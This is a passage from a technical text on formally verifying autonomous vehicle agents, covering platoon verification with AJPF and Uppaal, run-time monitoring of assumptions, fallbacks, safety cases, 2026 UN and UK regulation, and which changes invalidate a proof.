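The formula does not cover this plan, which is triggered when the agent loses the belief `safe`. If a driver switches on the cruise control at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind another car, the gap satisfies the invariant but fails the distance test, so the agent should brake. As printed, the agent has never believed `safe`, so it can't lose that belief and trigger the plan. The plan for reaching the speed limit makes it wait until it can accelerate, and none of the printed plans makes it respond if the car in front brakes hard.

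To close the gap, the engineer needs a formula such as

□(¬B safe ⇒ ◇A brake)

and a time limit, since "eventually" is no use here. AJPF cannot express the limit, so it has to go into ψ. Reading the sensor, passing the messages, running the agent's reasoning and building up pressure in the brakes must together take no longer than ε. Loos and colleagues assume for simplicity that a new acceleration takes effect instantly, so an engineer with real brakes would have to include their delay in ε. If the total is 0.8 seconds rather than 0.5, the required gap grows from 55 to 68 metres.

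The full condition ψ for this car requires that the measured gap never exceed the real one, that no car in front brake harder than B, that the command `accelerate` produce no more than A, and that `brake` produce at least b. The simulator described earlier shows that the limits on the two commands can't be taken for granted. The model also treats cars as points, so the engineer has to add the car's length unless the sensor measures from bumper to bumper. The weather affects several of these conditions at once. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² while the car in front has better tyres and can still brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is 119 metres.

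Loos and colleagues extended their proof to any number of cars and then to several lanes. They proved that accumulated reaction delays can't cause a crash, even far back in a long line of traffic, if every car keeps a safe distance from the one ahead. Each car can then stop in time, whatever the cars in front of it do. Lane changes are harder to combine because manoeuvres that are reasonable separately can conflict. If two cars move into a lane at the same time, one ahead of a third car and one behind it, the third car has to slow down for one and speed up for the other. They therefore let a car enter a lane only where it will be safely behind the next car and safely ahead of the one that follows.

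Dennis and colleagues also verified an agent that changes lane only when it believes the move is safe. This rule restricts only the agent's own lane changes. On a real motorway, ψ would also have to include the condition that every other driver leaves enough room before cutting in, which many drivers fail to do.

### Platoons: combining decisions and timing

In a platoon, a professional driver leads a line of vehicles that follow automatically, about 5 metres apart. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, whose agent tells the vehicle that will be behind the new one to open a gap of about 17 metres. When the gap is ready, the leader sends its agreement. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane manually, automatic speed control brings the vehicle to within 20 metres of the one ahead, and automatic steering then takes over. The vehicle behind then closes the gap.

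The requirements involve both decisions and timing, but AJPF handles only decisions. Maryam Kamali and her co-authors therefore used two tools in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*. AJPF checked one follower's program, with simple models of its vehicle and messages. Uppaal checked a model of a leader and three followers, built from automata with clocks.

| Tool | Property |
|---|---|
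| AJPF | Without the leader's agreement, the agent never starts a lane change |
| AJPF | Until it believes it is close to the vehicle ahead, it never turns on automatic steering |
| AJPF | Without permission to leave, it never turns off automatic speed control |
| Uppaal | If a vehicle has received an agreement, the vehicle behind its place has opened the gap |
| Uppaal | Joining takes 50 to 90 seconds |
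| Uppaal | Leaving takes 30 to 50 seconds |

The agent checks took around 12 hours, and the Uppaal checks took less than 3 seconds.

The lane-change property that AJPF checked covers only executions in which the agreement never arrives, but checking it would also catch an agent that moves early and receives the agreement afterwards. The model of the messages includes a leader that stays silent forever, so an agent that moved before the agreement came would make the same move in an execution where no agreement follows, and AJPF would find that execution.

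Together, the two tools support the claim that the agent starts a lane change only when there is room, provided that messages are genuine and arrive intact. Neither tool could establish this alone. The agent starts a lane change only after it believes that the leader has agreed, and the leader agrees only after the gap is open. The claim covers only the agent's command, because a person does the steering and can change lanes without waiting for it.

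### The theorem that joins the results

The platooning paper proves a theorem about when it is legitimate to combine results from AJPF and Uppaal. It divides the requirement into φ_a, which is about beliefs, goals and actions, and φ_t, which is about time. The whole platoon satisfies both if two conditions hold:

1. Each agent's actual program satisfies φ_a when AJPF runs it with untimed models of its vehicle and messages.
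2. The whole platoon satisfies φ_t when simple automata, which have the agents' inputs and outputs but no beliefs or goals, replace the agents.

Removing the timing from a model produces an over-approximation, which allows all the real behaviour and possibly more. For example, if a message in reality arrives within three seconds, the untimed model allows it to arrive at any time after it is sent. Anything AJPF proves with the untimed model therefore also holds with the real timing.

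The theorem does not allow requirements that put a time limit on a belief, such as "within five seconds, the agent believes that it has started". It does allow "the manoeuvre finishes within five seconds, and the agent believes that it has started", because each half needs only one tool to check it. The researchers also assume that the agents' reasoning takes no time.

The argument is weakest where simple automata replace the agents. The researchers built the automata by hand, extracted formulas that describe their behaviour, and checked these formulas against the agent's program. This is good evidence that the automata and the program correspond, but a finite list of formulas could miss something the program does. The researchers planned to generate the automata from the program automatically, which would be much more convincing.

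The published times are also inconsistent. According to the paper, changing lane takes 20 ± 5 seconds, while setting the spacing and approaching the vehicle ahead each take 10 ± 5. Joining consists of opening the gap, changing lane, approaching and closing the gap, so it should take 30 to 70 seconds, but the paper gives 50 to 90. Leaving should take 20 to 40 seconds, but the paper gives 30 to 50. Both published ranges fit exactly if setting the spacing takes 20 ± 5 seconds, so the Uppaal model probably used that figure. It would be worth checking the model before relying on these limits.

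The researchers wrote plans for the agent to handle late messages, intending the platoon to adjust to temporary delays and break up if a delay persisted. They had to leave these plans out because AJPF could not verify any property with them included. The verified agent therefore depends on working communication and has no verified response to late messages.

The study also does not verify that the vehicles keep their distance, which it leaves to control engineers. Suppose a platoon travels at 25 metres per second with gaps of 5 metres, and each vehicle holds its speed for up to a tenth of a second before it reacts. The reaction can use up 2.5 metres of the gap. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the one behind must manage at least 7.5 m/s², or about 94% as much, to pass the distance test. A loaded lorry behind an empty one might well fail.

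*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added reasoning about space to the method. It distinguishes a vehicle's reservation, the stretch of road it needs to operate safely, from its claim, the stretch it plans to move into. Requirements can then refer to the vehicles' positions, which AJPF's beliefs and Uppaal's clocks express only indirectly.

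### Monitoring an assumption

Some parts of ψ can never be proved, such as that a radio message will arrive or that a stranger's car cannot brake harder than 8 m/s². However, the vehicle can check some assumptions as it drives, using a program called a run-time monitor.

Late updates are the easiest case. A car can't prevent them, but it can use its clock to brake if no update has arrived after ε seconds. The distance test already allows for a car that accelerates for all of that time before braking, so the car is still safe. The engineer has replaced an assumption about the radio link with one about a timer in the car, which is far easier to justify.

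The engineer then has to choose the time limit. A longer limit makes it more likely that an update arrives in time, but reduces the acceleration that is safe. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) studies this choice by combining verified cruise control with a model of wireless communication. Under the distance test, with a 60-metre gap, both cars at 30 metres per second and the same brakes as before, raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds cuts the rear car's maximum safe acceleration from 3.5 to 0.4 m/s². If the other car sends ten updates a second and one in five goes missing at random, the chance of losing every update falls from about 3 in 10,000 over the shorter period to about 3 in a million over the longer one.

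Other assumptions are much harder to monitor. If a camera misses a motorcycle, a monitor that uses the same camera will miss it too, so detecting the error requires another source of information, which a different type of sensor may provide. The braking limit b is hard to check because the car may not detect that its brakes are too weak until it needs them. Before that, it can use only indirect signs, such as wheel slip or the outside temperature. The search robot cannot detect whether someone has moved in a square it is not observing, so its designers would do better to have it search the building again than to add a monitor.

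Monitoring also requires an assumption precise enough for a program to evaluate. Angelo Ferrando and colleagues write assumptions about the environment as trace expressions, which describe the sequences of events that the environment may produce. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* that the same expression serves as a property for the model checker and as a monitor on the running system. This removes the risk of proving a result under one assumption and monitoring a slightly different one. If the monitor never raises an alarm, the real events have stayed within the model that the checker explored.

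### After an assumption fails

When a monitor detects a violation, the proof no longer covers the vehicle. The vehicle may still be behaving well, but someone must have decided in advance what it should do next.

If the failed assumption is about a number, the vehicle can often switch to a worse value. A car that detects a wet road can lower b and recalculate the distance it needs. The proof by Loos and colleagues holds for any values of the constants, but it doesn't cover the car again until the gap satisfies the new invariant. At 30 m/s, with b reduced to 3 m/s², the invariant requires a gap of about 94 metres. A car only 55 metres behind needs time to slow down and drop back, and if the car in front brakes hard during that time, the two may collide.

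If the vehicle has no worse number to use, it needs a fallback such as stopping or handing over to a person. The fallback's own assumptions must still hold after the failure that triggered it. A car that stops because its main camera has failed should not rely on that camera to find the hard shoulder. The agent that Benjumea and colleagues added to their inspection robot is a fallback of this kind, and it has this problem because it shares a LiDAR with the navigation software.

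Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store and has a two-stage fallback. If the dose rate exceeds one limit, the robot slows down and continues its patrol. If the dose rate exceeds a higher limit, the robot halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both modes it ignores the operator's commands, to prevent an unsafe override. Halting is predictable and therefore easy to verify, but it leaves the robot where the radiation is worst, and the operator can't steer it out even if they see a way.

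Frequent alarms are a problem even when the fallback is safe. In Ishii's simulated drives, the proof's conditions failed in roughly a fifth of the stretches. A car that stopped each time would be useless and would endanger the traffic behind it. Engineers can widen the tolerances, but the proof then has to hold for the wider range.

In the scheme that Abeywickrama and colleagues propose, each monitor is linked to the safety claims that depend on the assumption it checks. A violation reopens those claims, and engineers then have to supply new evidence or a remedy. They also propose monitors that track a confidence score for each claim and reopen the claim if the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. They have implemented only the design stage so far, so there are no results yet on how well the monitors work in a moving robot.

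### Attaching a probability

An engineer who can neither prove nor monitor an assumption may still be able to measure how often it fails. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove theorems that use the reliability of a vehicle's parts to derive how often a property of its agent holds. In their example, which uses invented figures, sensor readings and actions are each correct 98% of the time, and the theorem would establish that 97% of the time the agent does not believe that anything bad has happened. They had begun to connect AJPF to PRISM to work towards such theorems. Abeywickrama and colleagues also use PRISM to calculate risks for their radiation robot.

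A figure such as "98% of the time" must specify whether it counts readings, journeys or something else. If 98% of individual readings are correct and errors occur independently, a sensor that takes ten readings a second has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting all 100 readings right over ten seconds. If the sensor works throughout 98% of journeys, it is far more reliable.

For an existing assume-guarantee proof, the engineer can get a useful limit without a probabilistic model checker. Suppose that ψ consists of n assumptions, and that assumption i fails at some point during a journey with probability pᵢ. If none of them fails, the proof guarantees ξ. Therefore

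P(ξ fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If three assumptions each fail on one journey in 100,000, the claim fails on at most three in 100,000. This limit holds even if the failures tend to occur together, as they might in heavy rain. Multiplying the probabilities that each assumption holds would require the failures to be independent.

The true figure may be much lower, because most failures do no harm. An error in the measured gap matters only if the car in front brakes hard before the next good reading. But the engineer still has to measure each pᵢ, and the same arithmetic applies as for road deaths. Showing with 95% confidence that an assumption fails on fewer than one journey in 100,000 takes about 300,000 journeys without a failure. Those journeys must take place in conditions like those in which the vehicle will operate, because journeys on dry roads provide no evidence about the brakes in the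 wet.

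## Using the proof in an approval and after changes

A regulator deciding whether to allow a vehicle on the road will normally receive a proof about its agent as part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer starts with a claim about the whole vehicle and divides it into narrower claims until each one rests on something a reviewer can examine, such as a test record, a calculation or a proof.

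HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes that developers of low-speed automated vehicles submit a safety case report for approval. It rejects a fixed list of requirements because the technology is changing quickly and there is no standard method for showing that these vehicles are safe. The safety case report would describe the vehicles and how they operate, and include the safety analysis, the test and evaluation results, and evidence of how the company manages safety. A proof about the agent would go with the test results, but it relies on the description of how the vehicles operate, which determines what the agent can encounter.

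### One branch for a junction rule

Suppose a developer wants to show that its car follows the part of Rule 170 about waiting for a safe gap. The branch of the safety case about the agent might look like this, with invented details:

| Part of the branch | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent chooses to enter a junction only when it believes that there is a safe gap and that no road user is in the way |
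| Formula | □(ItD enter ⇒ (B safe_gap ∧ B no_road_user)) |
| Verified code | Agent program 3.2 and interpreter 1.8, each with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files |
| Percepts covered | `at_junction`, `safe_gap`, `no_road_user`, `road_user` and `camera_blocked`, in all 32 combinations, free to change in every reasoning cycle |
| Result | AJPF finished the search and found no violation |
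| Tests of the formula | □¬ItD enter failed, so the agent does sometimes choose to enter. An agent altered to enter without looking violated the formula |

The formula uses ItD, the operator for intending an action, because `A enter` would stay true while the car crosses the junction, even if a pedestrian then stepped out. ItD avoids this problem if `enter` is the first step of its plan, because no percept can then arrive between the choice and the action.

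The branch so far concerns only beliefs. To reach a claim about the car, the developer has to add assumptions and support each one:

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| When the agent receives `safe_gap`, no approaching vehicle is closer than the required distance | Radar readings compared with surveyed positions |
| When it receives `no_road_user`, nobody is in the car's path or about to enter it | The measured rate of missed pedestrians and cyclists by day, at night and in rain |
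| No percept is more than 0.2 seconds old when the agent uses it | Timings with the computer fully loaded, and a timer that withdraws old percepts |
| After the command `enter`, the car clears the junction within 6 seconds | Track tests uphill with a full load |

The required distance depends on the last two assumptions. Traffic at 30 miles per hour covers 13.4 metres a second, so the car needs a gap of about 80 metres, plus nearly 3 metres in case the percept is 0.2 seconds old. A driver approaching at 40 miles per hour would cover 83 metres in under 5 seconds. The table is therefore missing an assumption about the speed of other traffic, and a reviewer can see this without knowing any temporal logic.

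### What certification takes for granted about drivers

*Verifying autonomous systems* describes certification as a negotiation in which the developer tries to convince a legal authority that it has dealt with the relevant safety requirements. When a person is in control, their good intentions are usually taken for granted. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) adds that people expect a trained driver or pilot to behave professionally, but no system requirement spells out what that means. As a result, there is also no written requirement for how software should behave when it replaces the driver.

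Verifying an agent requires someone to write down how it makes decisions, and lets a regulator examine its reasons as well as its behaviour. A car might break the speed limit because it has a false belief about the limit, or because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues think certification sometimes has to distinguish between these two cases.

An inspector might also be able to question the agent. In the design by Luckcuck and colleagues, an inspector asks a rover why it cannot go to a waypoint next to a drum of nuclear waste. The software gives the agent the instruction as a dry run and reports which rule prevents the move. A driving examiner can ask a candidate similar questions, but cannot confirm that the answer matches what the candidate would do. However, the dry run requires a modified reasoning cycle, so the developer would have to verify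 the agent with that modification.

One objection is that good intentions are only a small part of safe driving. A competent driver also recognises a cyclist half hidden by a hedge, and knows what to do when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. The British driving test includes reading a number plate from 20 metres and spotting hazards in video clips. Examiners can assume most other abilities, because nearly every candidate has spent at least 17 years among people, roads and weather.

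Fisher and colleagues' framework answers part of this objection. It divides an autonomous system into three layers:

| Layer | What it does | Example from aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds to the surroundings through feedback control | Autopilot |
| Rules | Follows written rules in normal situations | Rules of the Air |
| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules do not fit | Airmanship |

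For example, a car whose lane is blocked might use the principles layer to decide whether to drive on the wrong side of the road. Fisher and colleagues also suggest deriving requirements from how people get licences for the same task. For a car, the eyesight test could become a minimum distance at which the cameras must detect a pedestrian, and questions from the theory test could become formulas.

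This is a better answer about judgement than about perception. An engineer can verify some decisions to break a rule, with a formula such as

□(ItD cross_centre_line ⇒ (B lane_blocked ∧ B oncoming_lane_clear))

Regulators would still have to decide which rules the agent may break. Fisher and colleagues mention that, when they wrote, drivers in Germany were not allowed to exceed a speed limit even in a life-threatening situation.

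Unanticipated events are more difficult. Fisher and colleagues criticise existing certification for assuming that the set of hazards is finite and unchanging, and that engineers can identify them all beforehand. An agent's percept list depends on much the same assumption. If no percept represents a police officer's hand signals, the agent cannot apply its principles to them. The framework also does not prove that perception works, so the developer still has to measure how often the car misses cyclists like the one behind the hedge.

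Under the framework, regulators should also specify how active a system must be. Without such a requirement, an automated air traffic controller could prevent conflicts by grounding every aircraft. The junction branch has the same weakness, since a car that waits forever never violates the formula. A regulator could set a maximum wait when the way is clear, and the developer would need a tool that handles time, such as Uppaal, to check it.

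### What the rules and standards ask for

In 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations finished drafting two sets of rules for automated driving. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the forum adopted one, a Global Technical Regulation, on 24 June. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) explains that each participating country must then implement it through its own regulatory process. NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, asked for public comments on the draft to help the government decide its position (NHTSA, 2026).

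The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was still a draft in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted six months after the notification unless more than a fifth of them object.

A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that both sets of rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session records reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers still have to test their vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-road tests for the Global Technical Regulation. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict criteria for credibility.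 A developer who submits an AJPF result should expect similar questions about the credibility of the stand-in that supplied the percepts.

The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Wording proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply that comparison, as long as they explain their choice, and would not presume that any one approach is better. Under rules like these, manufacturers can use a formal proof as evidence but don't have to. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists further guidance, on evidence and the structure of safety cases, for a meeting on 16–20 November 2026.

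Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, designed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government asked for evidence about what the principles should contain. The Act doesn't prescribe a verification method, so a formal proof is again acceptable but not compulsory. Proofs about traffic rules are relevant to the requirement to drive legally, but a developer also needs measurements to show that the risk is low.

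ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. The 2018 edition recommends formal verification of software at levels C and D, though less strongly than inspection and static code analysis, and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. Developers also have to assess any tool that might fail to detect an error, so they would have to justify their confidence in AJPF. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cases such as a working camera failing to recognise a cyclist.

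UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and sets out the topics it has to cover. Developers can choose how to support their claims, so they may use formal proof but do not have to. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* describes it as guidance on design, verification, validation and the period after deployment, so it does not require a proof either.

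### What a change voids

Cars receive software updates and replacement parts for many years after approval. *Verifying autonomous systems* gives a basic rule for deciding what to redo. If the agent changes, engineers should revise the description of the agent and its inputs. If they learn something new about the surroundings, they should revise the reasoning that connects the agent to the larger system. For the junction branch, this works out as follows:

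| Change | AJPF's result | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer edits or reorders the plans | Void | Stand |
| The abstraction engine supplies a new percept | Void | Need an addition |
| An engineer rewrites the formula | Does not apply to the new formula | May need additions |
| The developer updates the GWENDOLEN interpreter | Void | Stand, except those about timing |
| The manufacturer fits a new camera | Stands | Void where they concern what the camera detects |
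| The developer retrains the perception network | Stands | Void where they concern what the network recognises |
| A motor update makes the car accelerate more slowly | Stands | The 6-second limit is void |

"Void" means the old result no longer covers the vehicle, even if the agent would still pass. Updating the interpreter can matter as much as editing the plans, because if a new version no longer picked the first applicable plan on the list, the taxi agent could choose a more damaging collision than necessary.

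Removing a percept usually doesn't invalidate the proof of this formula. If AJPF let each percept be present or absent independently, it has already checked executions in which that percept never arrives. Updating AJPF doesn't invalidate an old result either, unless the update fixes a fault that could have hidden a violation.

A new camera can also void the proof if the camera and its software can produce a combination of percepts that the engineer left out of the search, such as both `car_near` and `car_far` for the same direction.

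Repeating the proof is often easier than renewing the evidence for the assumptions. A developer could run checks like those of the taxi and platoon agents overnight after each change to the agent. If the developer retrains the perception network every month, repeating the 30,000 independent checks of occupied lanes described earlier means doing 1,000 a day. Engineers can test each new network on stored recordings, but if they also use the results to choose between networks, they will gradually select one that suits those recordings, and the measured error rate will be lower than the true one.

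### Keeping the argument up to date

Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that developers maintain safety cases largely by hand, a costly and error-prone process. The survey also found that analyses of what a change affects tend to be too pessimistic, so developers may repeat work unnecessarily.

Their 2025 tool, PRISM2GSN, automates part of the job for the radiation robot. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to diagram a safety case's claims, reasoning and evidence. When an engineer saves a file of requirements, the tool runs PRISM on the robot's model and rewrites the relevant part of the safety case. The new version has an overall claim and a narrower claim for each requirement, linked to that requirement's formula and result. Engineers still have to manually link results from RoboChart, the other verification tool the researchers used.

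The stage of Abeywickrama and colleagues' scheme that deals with changes to the robot is still a proposal. It would classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. During design, engineers would estimate how much work it would take to replace the evidence for each claim. After a change, they would use these estimates and each claim's importance to safety to decide what to redo first.

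The automated part also needs watching because the tool, as described, responds only when someone saves the requirements file. If an engineer changed the robot's model instead, for example by raising the chance that it strays into a forbidden zone, the safety case would show the old result until someone saved the requirements again.

The tool also passes on mistakes in the formulas. One requirement is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its cautious mode. The formula printed for it is

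P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)]

where F is PRISM's notation for ◇. It requires only that, with probability 1, there is some moment when the radiation is at warning level and the robot is in cautious mode. A robot that responded to one warning and ignored every later one could satisfy it. Regenerating the safety case would keep the claim and the result together, but the claim would still be wrong.

The same approach could help with an agent proof. A developer could record checksums for the agent, the interpreter and the perception network in the safety case. For each update, the build software could then flag every claim that depends on a changed file. Engineers would be less likely to release a new network with the old network's error rates still listed as evidence.

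### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put these questions to anyone who claims to have a verified agent:

1. Which program did the checker run, and is exactly that version in the vehicle?
2. What is the formula, symbol for symbol, and has someone who didn't write it compared it with the original rule?
3. Did the search finish, and how many maps, layouts or traffic situations did it cover?
4. Which percepts could the agent receive, which combinations did you exclude, and when could they change?
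5. Have you shown that the formula's condition can become true, and that a deliberately faulty agent fails the check?
6. Would a vehicle that never moved pass?
7. How soon must the agent respond, and which tool or test establishes that?
8. What has to be true of the sensors, brakes and other road users, and how often have you measured each assumption failing?
9. Does every command do what the agent's programmers think it does, and who tested that on the vehicle?
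10. How does the vehicle detect that an assumption has failed, and does its response rely on the part that failed?
11. What has changed since the check, including retrained networks and replacement parts, and what did you redo?
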